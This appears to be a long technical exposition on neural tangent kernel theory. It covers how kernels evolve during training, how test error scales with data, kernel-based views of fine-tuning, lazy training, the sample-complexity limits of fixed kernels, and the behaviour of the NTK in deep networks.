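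For networks with pooling, the fixed kernel predicted the final test accuracy better than the training curve. The infinite-width NTK came within 4 points of the pooled network's test accuracy. But when Lee and colleagues trained the linear approximation of that network, it was still below 90% accuracy on the training set after more than 10 million steps, while the network fitted the data almost perfectly. Pooling makes the kernel's condition number larger by a factor of about 1,024, the number of pixels, and the linear model's kernel can't change during training to speed up learning in the slow directions.

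### How the kernel changes during training

The equation for the outputs in terms of $\hat\Theta_t$ is exact, so under gradient flow a network can depart from its linear approximation only if its kernel changes. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked this change in ResNet20, a small residual network, over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They measured the distance between the kernel matrices at times $t$ and $t'$ by

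$$1-\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(\hat\Theta_t\,\hat\Theta_{t'}^{\top}\big)}{\|\hat\Theta_t\|\,\|\hat\Theta_{t'}\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is zero if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, so it ignores growth in the overall size of the kernel and registers only changes in its shape.

The kernel changed quickly for two to three epochs and then at a slower, roughly constant speed that never fell to zero. The same thing happened with a constant learning rate, so scheduled cuts in the learning rate do not explain the slowdown. Fort and colleagues also copied a network at different points in training and trained the copies on different random batches. Copies made in the first epochs ended in separate low-loss regions, with a barrier of higher error on the straight line between them, but copies made after two or three epochs, about when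 the kernel's change slowed, ended in the same region.

One experiment tested how useful the changing kernel was by training a network normally up to some epoch, replacing it with its linear approximation at that point, and training the linear model from there. Switching after three or four epochs cut the test error at least threefold compared with linearising at the start. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as 200 epochs of ordinary training. However, the linear model begins with the function the network has already learned, so some of this improvement comes from a better starting point rather than a better kernel.

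They also tested whether large learning rates caused the gap by continuing ordinary training at a very low rate instead of switching to the linear model. Ordinary training still did better when the switch came in the first few epochs, but the two were nearly equal when it came later. A kernel taken a few epochs into training can therefore describe the rest of training at a low rate, but the initial kernel describes neither the training curve nor the result.

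### How error falls with more data

A gap of a few points at one dataset size could shrink or grow with more data. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore measured how fast test error falls as the training set size $N$ grows. They fitted $\text{error}\propto N^{-\beta}$ to the test errors of a network, the linear model given by its empirical NTK at initialisation, and its infinite-width NTK. The network was a Myrtle CNN, a compact convolutional architecture, with 64 channels in its first layer. The task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10.

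Vyas and colleagues chose conditions that favour the kernel. All three models used the NTK parameterisation, the squared loss, the same optimiser and a learning rate below the critical value, so they would coincide at infinite width.

| Model (2022) | Exponent $\beta$ | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical NTK at initialisation | 0.185 | about 42 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | about 26 times |
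| Network | 0.307 | about 10 times |

The network kept its advantage when the optimiser or learning rate changed, with exponents from 0.262 to 0.333. Networks with initial widths of 16 and 1,024 had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279, so even the wider one was far from the kernel regime.

At greater widths, networks do move towards the theory's predictions. Vyas and colleagues widened a five-layer network up to 4,096 channels on a task with 1,000 images of house numbers. The error of its empirical NTK fell towards that of the infinite-width NTK. The network's own error first fell and then rose towards the same value, so in this setting converging to the kernel made the network worse. They noted that the equivalence between network and kernel applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, while most practical networks have far more examples than neurons in a layer.

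The kernel at the end of training is much better. Vyas and colleagues fitted this "after-kernel" to the data without starting from the trained network's outputs, which avoids the ambiguity in the experiment by Fort and colleagues. When they took the kernel from a network trained on $N$ images and fitted it to the same $N$ images, its accuracy was very close to the network's. The change in the kernel is therefore enough to account for the network's advantage in accuracy.

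But no single improved kernel could replace the initial one in the theory. The after-kernel kept improving as the network's training set grew from 1,000 to about a million images, even when each kernel was fitted to only 500 images. When the after-kernel of a network trained on 64,000 images was held fixed and fitted to more data, its error fell with an exponent of only 0.097.

They also questioned whether the kernel has a fast early phase and a slow later one. For about 140 batches, or half an epoch, the network and its linear model behaved alike, and the kernel's accuracy hardly changed. After that, the kernel's test error followed a power law until their measurements ended at 32 epochs. On ordinary axes, a power law looks like a sharp early drop followed by a plateau. Fort and colleagues' measurements are compatible with this, so the evidence for two distinct phases is weaker than it first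 appeared.

### Infinite-width kernels on millions of examples

How accurate these kernels can become is a separate question from whether a network behaves like its own kernel. *Neural Tangents* reported in 2019 that kernel accuracy on CIFAR-10 grew roughly with the logarithm of the dataset size. Li, Wang and colleagues reached 89% on CIFAR-10 with an NNGP kernel in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019). They averaged over small neighbourhoods instead of the whole image, added mirror images to the training set, and preprocessed each image with a layer built from random image patches. Their result matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning prominent in 2012.

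In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) used datasets about a hundred times larger than earlier work had. Computing a standard Gaussian kernel for CIFAR-10 takes less than a minute on one GPU, while computing the kernel of a 10-layer Myrtle network takes about 300 GPU hours. The researchers divided the work among many machines and solved the linear equations iteratively, without inverting the kernel matrix. With 5 million examples, the matrix took up about 100 terabytes.

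With CIFAR-10 expanded twentyfold by adding altered copies of its images, the kernel reached 91.2%, the highest published accuracy for a pure kernel method at the time. A finite Myrtle network with data augmentation had reached 96.0%. With 1.6 million CIFAR-5m images instead, the kernel scored 89.1% on the CIFAR-10 test set, nearly the same as the 89.0% scored by an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-5m. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, the kernel scored 44.7%, while two finite networks without augmentation had scored 43.1% and 45.4%.

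The kernels also did well on data other than images. On a protein benchmark with 82,000 to 284,000 examples, they beat the best reported results on three of six data splits. On a task predicting the biological activity of molecules, their average precision was 0.265, compared with 0.202 and 0.227 for two basic finite networks and 0.301 for the best method. These results show that a fixed kernel can predict well, especially on tasks for which people have not spent years refining networks, but they do not show whether finite networks learn the same functions.

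The amount of computation was still the main obstacle. For a pooled kernel, it grows with the square of the number of pixels, so a standard $224\times224$ photograph needs 2,401 times as much as a $32\times32$ CIFAR-10 image.

### Small datasets and fine-tuning

If the equivalence requires far more neurons than examples, the kernel should do best on small datasets. This matched early experiments, in which the NTK did worse than networks on standard image benchmarks but performed well with hundreds of examples. The computation is also manageable at this scale. Golikov and colleagues put the practical limit for solving the equations directly at about 10,000 examples and considered 100,000 infeasible without major optimisation.

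Fine-tuning also often uses few examples. It takes a model already trained on a large general dataset, a stage called pretraining, and trains it further on a specific task. Because the starting weights are not random, the infinite-width theorems do not apply, but one can still compute the empirical NTK at the pretrained weights.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, did this for RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They used 14 text classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, and five random samples of each. A prompt turned each task into a missing-word problem. After a film review, for instance, the model might have to choose between "great" and "terrible".

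Malladi and colleagues called fine-tuning kernel-like only if it met conditions beyond equal accuracy. The linear approximation had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel had to stay roughly the same. The kernel came close to the accuracy of fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 tasks met all the conditions. They set the thresholds by hand, and some are loose. The kernel counted as fixed even if its entries changed, on average, by almost twice their original size.

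| Accuracy, 64 examples per class (2022) | Fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| News topics (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Their explanation is that a good prompt makes the new task a special case of what the model already does. If wider pretrained models start with a smaller error on the task, then in the infinite-width limit the model needs only an infinitesimal adjustment. They proved that fine-tuning is linear with fixed features in this case. The failures fit this account. The prompt for question types was only a colon, which gives the model little indication of the task. When they replaced the prompts with a new output layer, the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap had been 3 points.

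News topics are another case where the kernel nearly matched the accuracy of fine-tuning with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, even though the training was not kernel-like. Malladi and colleagues suggested that a small learning rate would solve the task in the kernel regime, but that the rate that gave the best accuracy was larger and took the model out of that regime.

Adam requires a different kernel. Early in training, it roughly uses only the sign of each gradient component, so the change in the output at $x$ after a step on $x'$ is proportional to $\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\theta f(x'))$. The kernel view also offers a reason why LoRA works. LoRA fine-tunes small added matrices instead of all the weights. At the start of fine-tuning, this amounts to a random projection of the gradients, which approximately preserves their inner products and hence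 the kernel.

Later work has tried to guarantee the kernel regime. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that fine-tuning is not always close to linear, and adds a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights to keep it close to linear. The kernel's eigenvalues then help to predict performance and to choose which layers to train. This makes the theory more useful, but because the penalty changes the training method, the result is not evidence that ordinary fine-tuning is lazy. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the NTK stays stable during fine-tuning for networks that include transformer decoders, the architecture of most current language models, if they are wide enough.

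Measurements have also moved to larger models. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (November 2026) tests whether the kernel stays nearly constant in the language model LLaMA-3-8B, to support a theory of fine-tuning based on the NTK of the output layer. Like the other work on fine-tuning, it studies a model that already has useful representations, so it does not test whether a fixed kernel can describe how a model learns them during pretraining. Huang and Deng write that research has shifted since the early 2020s from lazy training to the dynamics of feature learning.

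## What a fixed kernel cannot learn efficiently

Experiments measured how far particular networks departed from their kernels, and theory can identify functions for which the difference must be large. Theory also shows that a model can behave like a fixed kernel without being wide, or even being a neural network.

### Lazy training by output scale

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, compared how far the parameters must move to fit the labels with how far they can move before the gradients change. Write $\nabla f$ and $\nabla^2f$ for the first and second derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the parameters, both at initialisation. If the outputs start at a distance $\|y-f_0\|$ from the labels, the parameters must move about $\|y-f_0\|/\|\nabla f\|$. The gradients change by an amount comparable to their own size after a move of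 about $\|\nabla f\|/\|\nabla^2f\|$. Dividing the required move by the available one gives

$$R=\|y-f_0\|\,\frac{\|\nabla^2f\|}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

When $R$ is far below 1, the model fits the labels before its gradients have changed noticeably. Its kernel therefore stays almost fixed, which is called lazy training.

Multiplying the model's output by a constant $\alpha$ multiplies both derivatives by $\alpha$, so the numerator of $R$ gains one factor of $\alpha$ and the denominator gains two. $R$ therefore falls like $1/\alpha$, provided that the starting output does not also grow. Subtracting the starting function from the model ensures this, because it makes the starting output zero without changing the gradients. Chizat and colleagues proved that the gap between such a model and its linear approximation is then of order $1/\alpha$ over any fixed training time, once time is rescaled to match.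 For strongly convex losses such as the squared loss, the bound holds for all time if the model has enough parameters to fit any labels near its starting point.

A model with one parameter shows the effect. Let $f(\theta)=\alpha(\theta^2-1)$, start at $\theta=1$, and let the label be 3. With $\alpha=1$, $\theta$ must reach 2 to fit the label, which doubles the gradient and quadruples the kernel, since the kernel is the squared gradient. With $\alpha=100$, $\theta$ only has to reach 1.015, and the kernel grows by 3%. $R$ is 1.5 in the first case and 0.015 in the second.

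Width affects the same ratio, $R$. For a network with one hidden layer whose output is $a(n)$ times a sum over $n$ neurons, each contributing zero on average, Chizat and colleagues found that $R$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt n+1/(n\,a(n))$. The NTK parameterisation has $a(n)=1/\sqrt n$, so $R$ vanishes as the network widens. With $a(n)=1/n$ the bound does not shrink, and this scaling is the starting point for parameterisations that keep feature learning at infinite width. Larger initial weights also make training lazier if the starting output stays small. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by $2^L$.

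The condition on the starting output rules out some models. In *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) studied models that approximate a large table of numbers by a sum of products of vectors. Such a model has an NTK limit if the vectors in each product are separate parameters, but not if each product uses one vector repeatedly. In the second case, one obstacle for a square table is that the model's diagonal entries are sums of squares, which cannot cancel to give a starting output near zero.

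Lazy networks did badly in 2019 experiments by Chizat and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, a widened VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% with lazy training at $\alpha=10^7$. The lazy version reached only 61.0% on the training set, so much of the gap comes from slow optimisation under a badly conditioned kernel. Exact convolutional kernels did far better in the same year. In a smaller but more informative experiment, a network with 50 hidden neurons learned from 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, labelled by a network with three neurons. Its test error rose with the scale of the initial weights until it levelled off at the error of the linear model.

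### How many examples a polynomial needs

To find out what the linear model misses, take inputs of $d$ numbers, drawn uniformly from a sphere. The NTK of a fully connected network with Gaussian weights then depends only on the angle between two inputs, whatever the depth. Because such a kernel treats all directions alike, its eigenfunctions, the counterparts of the eigenvectors of a kernel matrix, are polynomials grouped by degree. All polynomials in the group of degree $k$ have the same eigenvalue $\xi_k$, and the number of independent ones is

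$$B(d,k)=\frac{2k+d-2}{k}\binom{k+d-3}{k-1}\approx\frac{d^k}{k!}.$$

The similarity of an input to itself, $K(x,x)$, is the sum of $\xi_k\,B(d,k)$ over all degrees $k$. Because this sum is bounded and $B(d,k)$ grows like $d^k$, $\xi_k$ is at most of order $d^{-k}$. With $N$ examples, the corresponding eigenvalues of the kernel matrix are about $N\xi_k$. Polynomials of much higher degree are nearly uncorrelated between different training points, so together they act like a constant added to the diagonal of the matrix. Kernel regression learns the components whose $N\xi_k$ exceeds this constant, so learning those of degree $k$ requires $N$ to be of order $d^k$.

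| Degree $k$, for $d=100$ | Independent polynomials | $d^k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 5,049 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 171,600 | 1,000,000 |

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved this for large $d$ in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*. If $N$ lies well between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$, kernel regression recovers the part of the target of degree up to $\ell$ and essentially nothing of the rest. No weighted sum of similarities to the training points can recover more than a negligible part of the rest, even if the weights are chosen with full knowledge of the target, so better regularisation or longer training cannot help.

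The numbers in the table are scales rather than exact thresholds because the theorem does not specify the constants. With 100 dimensions, 60,000 examples should be plenty for a quadratic but too few for a cubic. The function $x_1^3-3x_1$ is almost uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree, so the kernel does no better on this target than a constant prediction until $N$ approaches $d^3$.

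### Targets with a hidden direction

That cubic depends on a single coordinate. A network can use this by turning its first-layer weights towards that coordinate, but a kernel that treats all directions alike gains no advantage from it.

The simplest case is a target that is a single neuron, $\phi(w_\star\cdot x)$. Ghorbani and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, under some conditions on $\phi$, gradient descent on a one-neuron network learns this target from about $d\log d$ examples. For $d=100$, that is about 460, ignoring constants. If $\phi$ is not a polynomial, kernel regression retains some error when $N$ is any fixed power of $d$. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) independently showed that to express even a single ReLU neuron with large weights, random features need either a number of features or coefficients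 that grow exponentially with $d$.

A one-neuron network has exactly the form of the target, which is a generous head start. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, removed much of it. Their target is a polynomial of degree $k$ that depends on $r$ unknown directions, and their network has one hidden layer of ordinary ReLU neurons. It needs about

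$$N\approx d^2r+d\,r^k$$

examples, up to constants and logarithms, compared with $d^k$ for a kernel. With $d=100$, one hidden direction and degree 4, these are about ten thousand and a hundred million.

The inputs must be standard Gaussian, and the training procedure is stylised. It removes the best linear fit from the labels and takes one very large gradient step on the first layer, with weight decay strong enough to erase the initial weights. It then redraws the biases and trains only the output layer. The network's initial output must be zero or small. The most restrictive condition is that the target's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the inputs, must have rank $r$, so that its column space contains every hidden direction.

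The large step depends on this matrix, $H$. For a first-layer weight vector $w$, the leading term of the gradient is proportional to $Hw$, which lies entirely in the space of hidden directions. After one step, the neurons' weight vectors therefore point along directions in which the target varies, and fitting the output layer becomes a problem in $r$ dimensions instead of $d$. The factor $d^2$ comes from sampling noise. A random $w$ of length 1 overlaps with any given direction by only about $1/\sqrt d$, so the useful part of the gradient has roughly that size, while the sampling error in $d$ coordinates is about $\sqrt{d/N}$. The useful part is much larger than the error once $N$ is well above $d^2$.

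The argument fails without the rank condition. The second derivative of $x_1^3-3x_1$ is $6x_1$, which averages to zero, so the theorem does not cover the cubic that the kernel cannot learn efficiently. A quadratic plus a quartic in $x_1$ can satisfy the condition. Damian and colleagues also constructed polynomials that depend on one direction and violate the condition. Gradient methods should need about $d^{k/2}$ examples to learn them. This bound is heuristic, because it treats random sampling errors as if an adversary had chosen them, but it suggests that even with learned features, the number of examples needed can grow with the degree, with half the kernel's exponent.

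The network can reuse the directions it has learned. Retraining the output layer to fit a new polynomial of the same $r$ directions takes about $r^k$ examples, regardless of $d$.

### When the inputs have structure too

Fixed kernels have passed 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about a million images, most of them altered copies. This is hard to explain if kernels need $d^k$ examples to learn a polynomial of degree $k$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so learning even a quadratic would take more than nine million examples.

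Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, answered that real inputs do not fill all directions equally. In their model the target depends on $d_0$ directions, and the inputs vary more along these than along the others, with variance $v$ instead of 1. The number that counts for the kernel is then an effective dimension,

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\max\big(d_0,\;d/v\big),$$

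and learning degree $k$ takes about $d_{\text{eff}}^k$ examples. Take $d=1{,}024$ and $d_0=16$. If $v=1$, a quadratic needs about a million examples. If $v=64$, the effective dimension is 16 and about 256 are enough, as if someone had told the kernel in advance which directions to use. In simulations with these values of $d$ and $d_0$, the kernel's error curves for different $v$ nearly coincided once Ghorbani and colleagues adjusted the number of examples for $d_{\text{eff}}$. The network's error was substantially lower.

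Images roughly fit this picture. Most of their variation, and most of the information about what they show, is in low spatial frequencies, the broad patches of light and dark. To test the idea, Ghorbani and colleagues added noise to the high frequencies of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, so that the inputs spread over more directions. The kernels were about as accurate as the networks on the original images, but the kernels' accuracy fell much faster as the noise increased. Replacing low frequencies with noise had the same effect, both on Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10, where they compared a small convolutional network with its NTK.

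The $d^k$ limit assumes a kernel that depends only on the angle between whole inputs. It therefore does not apply to convolutional kernels, which compare images patch by patch and so have built-in structure that fully connected kernels lack.

The case for fixed kernels is strongest with little data. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) measures the test error of the NTK's mean predictor minus that of the network. The NTK fell well behind after about 1,000 examples on targets with a few hidden directions and on staircase functions, whose terms add one variable at a time, as in $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$. On CIFAR-10 it kept up until about 10,000 examples, so learning features helped little on smaller datasets, which is evidence against the view that fixed kernels fail on all realistic tasks.

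### A separation for every input distribution

The distribution of the inputs can greatly shrink the kernel's disadvantage, but learned features keep an advantage even when methods have to work on every distribution. All earlier proofs of an advantage assumed a particular distribution. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) proves the general case, which Feldman and colleagues had posed as an open problem in 2026.

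The inputs consist of $m$ blocks of $m^2$ bits. Each target function makes one check per block, that certain bits have certain values, and returns "true" if at least one check succeeds. Any fixed list of features that can represent all these functions, each as the sign of a weighted sum, must contain at least $2^{cm}$ features for some constant $c$. This applies to the linear approximation of a network as well, because its features are the gradients at initialisation. Barzilai proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer learns every function in the class to expected error $\varepsilon$, under any distribution, with total computation of at most

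$$\exp\!\big(O(m^{2/3}\log^2(m/\varepsilon))\big).$$

Training again takes one step on the hidden layer and then updates only the output layer. The step uses only the sign of each gradient component, and random noise in the biases makes different neurons respond to different examples. A few neurons respond only to a small group of "true" examples. After the step, each of these neurons works as a counter. Its pre-activation falls by about one for each bit of a new input that differs from the same bit in all of those examples. Combinations of counters approximate the checks. Useful neurons are very rare, so the network has to be enormously wide to contain enough of them.

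Earlier in 2026, Patel had shown that the same class can be learned more efficiently than with fixed features, but with a specialised algorithm that does not train a network. Barzilai's network is closer to practice, though its wiring already matches the division into blocks. The advantage is also asymptotic. With all unspecified constants set to 1, the bound on the network's computation drops below the bound on the number of features only when $m$ is in the hundreds of millions or more. The theorem therefore shows that the advantage exists in principle, but it cannot be used to predict how networks of ordinary size behave.

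*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) finds that the NTK is exponentially sub-optimal for learning functions built by composing simpler ones.

### Why extra layers add little to a ReLU kernel

Some functions have compact deep networks but no compact shallow ones, but this advantage of depth does not carry over to the NTK of fully connected ReLU networks. Bietti and Bach (2020) proved in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* that, on the sphere, the eigenvalues of this NTK decay like $k^{-d}$ as the degree $k$ grows, at every fixed depth. The rate of decay determines how smooth a function must be for the kernel to represent it with finite norm, so deep and shallow kernels represent the same functions, apart from a restriction on some shallow ones.

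The explanation lies in the kernel's shape near identical and opposite inputs. Everywhere else it is a smooth function of the correlation between the inputs. Take a network at the edge of chaos, with pre-activation variances of 1, and two inputs with correlation $1-t$. For small $t$, the slope of the ReLU correlation map is about $1-\frac{\sqrt2}{\pi}\sqrt t$. In the recursion for the NTK, this slope multiplies $\Theta^l$, which is close to $l$ for nearly identical inputs. Layer $l+1$ therefore lowers the kernel by a further $l\,\frac{\sqrt2}{\pi}\sqrt t$, and adding up the layers gives

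$$\Theta^L\approx L-\frac{L(L-1)}{\sqrt2\,\pi}\,\sqrt t.$$

Since $\sqrt t$ is proportional to the angle between the inputs, the kernel has a sharp peak at angle zero. More layers make the peak steeper but don't change the power of $t$. This power controls how fast the eigenvalues decay, much as a kink in a function controls how slowly its Fourier coefficients shrink. If the first non-integer power is $t^\nu$, the eigenvalues decay like $k^{-d-2\nu+1}$. The NTK has $\nu=\tfrac12$, so its eigenvalues decay like $k^{-d}$. Those of the NNGP kernel, which has $\nu=\tfrac32$, decay faster, like $k^{-d-2}$.

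The kernel also has a $\sqrt t$ term from opposite inputs. This term adds to the one from identical inputs for polynomials of even degree and subtracts from it for odd degree. With one hidden layer and no biases, the two terms cancel for odd degrees, and the eigenvalues are exactly zero for all large odd degrees. A third layer removes this restriction, but so does adding a bias to the shallow network.

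Accuracy on real data hardly depended on depth either. With 50,000 training images, Bietti and Bach obtained accuracies between 98.46% and 98.53% on MNIST from NTKs with two to five layers, and between 90.50% and 90.65% on Fashion-MNIST. The Laplace kernel, $e^{-\|x-x'\|}$, which has the same eigenvalue decay on the sphere but no connection with neural networks, scored 98.39% on MNIST and 90.38% on Fashion-MNIST.

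The theorem concerns very high degrees at a fixed dimension, but in 100 dimensions a realistic dataset is only large enough to learn the first few degrees. At these low degrees the constants matter, and they depend on depth. Other activation functions can also behave differently. With a step function in place of ReLU, the NNGP kernel of an $L$-layer network has $\nu=1/2^{L-1}$, so each extra layer slows the eigenvalue decay and enlarges the kernel's set of functions. However, gradient descent cannot train the hidden layers of such a network, because the step function has slope zero almost everywhere. With smooth activations, the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of $k$, and the theorem gives no exact rate to compare across depths. *A Spectral Analysis of Dot-product Kernels* (Scetbon and Harchaoui, 2020) relates these faster rates to the coefficients of the kernel's power series.

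Bietti and Bach left convolutional kernels as an open question, and suggested that depth might make them more stable under small image deformations. Their result is also for fixed depth $L$ as the degree $k$ grows. The factor in front of $k^{-d}$ grows like $L^2$, or like $L$ after dividing the kernel by its value on identical inputs, so the theorem does not determine the spectrum as depth goes to infinity.

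## What the kernel becomes when an infinitely wide network is made very deep

Bietti and Bach held the depth fixed. One can instead hold the training set fixed, take the width to infinity to get the limiting NTK, and then let the depth $L$ grow. This order of limits suits networks that are much wider than they are deep, and *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) notes that practical networks normally are. The order matters because the NTK does not become constant if width and depth grow together, a result that *MLPs at the EOC* (2025) attributes to a 2020 proof by Hanin and Nica.

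*Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2020) uses the width-first limit to separate two questions that earlier work on deep random networks had treated as one. The condition number $\kappa$ of the kernel matrix determines whether gradient descent can fit the training labels in a reasonable time, and the mean predictor $\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$ determines whether the fitted network's output on a new input depends on that input.

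### Two recursions

Give all inputs the settled pre-activation variance $q^*$. The recursion for the NTK then splits into one equation for the diagonal of the kernel matrix and one for the entries off it:

$$\Theta^{l+1}(x,x)=\chi_1\,\Theta^{l}(x,x)+q^*,\qquad \Theta^{l+1}(x,x')=\mathcal C'(c^l)\,\Theta^{l}(x,x')+q^*c^{l+1}.$$

The diagonal starts at $q^*$, so it is a geometric series,

$$\Theta^L(x,x)=q^*\,\frac{\chi_1^L-1}{\chi_1-1},$$

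which becomes $Lq^*$ when $\chi_1=1$. The off-diagonal entries depend on the correlation between the two inputs, but after many layers all pairs of distinct inputs have nearly the same correlation, and their kernel entries become nearly equal too.

Suppose that every off-diagonal entry is $r$ times the diagonal. The vector of ones is then an eigenvector, with eigenvalue $1+(N-1)r$ times the diagonal. All other eigenvalues equal $1-r$ times the diagonal, so

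$$\kappa=\frac{1+(N-1)\,r}{1-r}.$$

The ratio $r$ tends to 1 in the ordered phase and to 0 in the chaotic phase. At the edge of chaos, it tends to a fraction between 0 and 1.

### The ordered phase

When $\chi_1<1$, correlations tend to 1 and the slope $\mathcal C'(c^l)$ tends to $\chi_1$. The two recursions therefore become identical, and every entry of the matrix tends to $p^*=q^*/(1-\chi_1)$. For $\chi_1=0.9$, this limit is $10\,q^*$.

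To see how fast the entries merge, subtract one recursion from the other. The gap $g^l=\Theta^l(x,x)-\Theta^l(x,x')$ satisfies

$$g^{l+1}=\chi_1\,g^l+\big(\chi_1-\mathcal C'(c^l)\big)\,\Theta^l(x,x')+q^*(1-c^{l+1}).$$

For smooth activations, the last two terms are proportional to $1-c^l$ and therefore to $\chi_1^l$. Each layer multiplies the existing gap by $\chi_1$ and adds a new contribution about as large as what remains of each earlier one. After $L$ layers there are $L$ contributions, so the gap is of order $L\chi_1^L$. The largest eigenvalue tends to $Np^*$ while the others shrink with the gap, so $\kappa$ grows like $N\chi_1^{-L}/L$. With $\chi_1=0.9$, going from 50 to 100 layers multiplies $\kappa$, and therefore the training time, by about 97.

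The mean predictor behaves much better than the matrix. The kernel is a constant plus a small part that depends on the data, $\Theta=p^*+L\chi_1^L A$. Inverting the training matrix divides by $L\chi_1^L$ in every direction except the constant one, and the informative part of $\Theta(x,X)$ contains the same factor, so the two cancel. The earlier example had two training points with similarity 0.99, labels 3 and 0, and weights of about 151 and $-149$. A new input with similarities 0.995 and 0.992 to these points gets the prediction 1.95, a sensible value between the labels, even though all the similarities are almost equal. Xiao and colleagues proved that the mean predictor has a finite limit that still depends on the inputs, provided that the limiting matrix $A$ on the training set is invertible. An ordered network could therefore generalise at any depth if it were trained to the end, but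 training it that far is the obstacle.

### The chaotic phase

Above $\chi_1=1$ the diagonal grows like $\chi_1^L$, but the off-diagonal entries stay finite. At the stable correlation $c^*$ the slope of the correlation map is below 1, and the second recursion settles at

$$\Theta^L(x,x')\to\frac{q^*c^*}{1-\mathcal C'(c^*)}.$$

Suppose $\chi_1=1.1$, $c^*=0.5$ and $\mathcal C'(c^*)=0.9$. After 100 layers the diagonal entries are about $138{,}000\,q^*$ and the other entries are about $5\,q^*$. Dividing the matrix by its diagonal value gives almost the identity, and $\kappa$ tends to 1. All components of the training error then decay at almost the same rate, which makes optimisation very easy.

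The same growth ruins the predictions. The inverse of the training matrix is now roughly a division by the diagonal, and

$$f(x)\approx\frac{1}{\Theta^L(x,x)}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,\Theta^L(x,x_i).$$

When the labels average to zero, the part of $\Theta^L(x,x_i)$ that is common to all training points cancels. The part that distinguishes them decays like $L\,\mathcal C'(c^*)^L$, so the prediction is of order $L\,(\mathcal C'(c^*)/\chi_1)^L$. It fades over the depth scale

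$$\xi_*=-\frac{1}{\log\big(\mathcal C'(c^*)/\chi_1\big)},$$

which is 5 layers in the example, compared with 9.5 for the correlations alone. Without balanced labels, the prediction decays more slowly, like $\chi_1^{-L}$, but the slower part is the same for every new input. Xiao and colleagues compare such a network to a hash function, which stores each example under a code that bears no relation to the codes of similar examples.

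In deep chaotic networks, the NNGP kernel loses information more slowly than the NTK because its diagonal does not grow. Its predictions fade with depth on the same scale as the correlations, $\xi_c$, and it outperformed the NTK in calculations by Xiao and colleagues. Training every layer is a disadvantage here because the lower layers contribute mostly to the NTK's diagonal.

### The edge of chaos

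At $\chi_1=1$ the diagonal is $Lq^*$, and the rate at which correlations approach 1 determines how much of this growth the off-diagonal entries share. For smooth activations, $\mathcal C(c)\approx c+(1-c)^2/\beta$ and $1-c^l\approx\beta/l$. Differentiating the first expression and inserting the second gives

$$\mathcal C'(c^l)\approx1-\frac{2(1-c^l)}{\beta}\approx1-\frac2l.$$

For ReLU, $\mathcal C'(c)\approx1-\tfrac32s\sqrt{1-c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c^l}\approx2/(sl)$, so the slope is about $1-3/l$. The constants $\beta$ and $s$ have cancelled. Write the slope as $1-a/l$, with $a=2$ or $a=3$, and try $\Theta^l(x,x')\approx r\,l\,q^*$ in the second recursion, where $c^{l+1}$ is now close to 1:

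$$r\,(l+1)=\Big(1-\frac al\Big)\,r\,l+1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r=\frac{1}{1+a}.$$

The ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal entries is therefore $1/3$ for smooth activations and $1/4$ for ReLU, whatever the inputs. These fractions come from the sum over layers. Each layer contributes $q^*$ to a diagonal entry. In an off-diagonal entry, the contribution of layer $l$ is multiplied by the slopes of all later layers, whose product is about $(l/L)^a$, and the average of $(l/L)^a$ over the layers is $1/(1+a)$. In a deep ReLU network, the layer halfway up contributes an eighth as much to the similarity of two distinct inputs as the last layer does.

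Inserting $r$ into the formula for the condition number gives

$$\kappa\to\frac{N+2}{2}\ \text{ for smooth activations},\qquad \kappa\to\frac{N+3}{3}\ \text{ for ReLU}.$$

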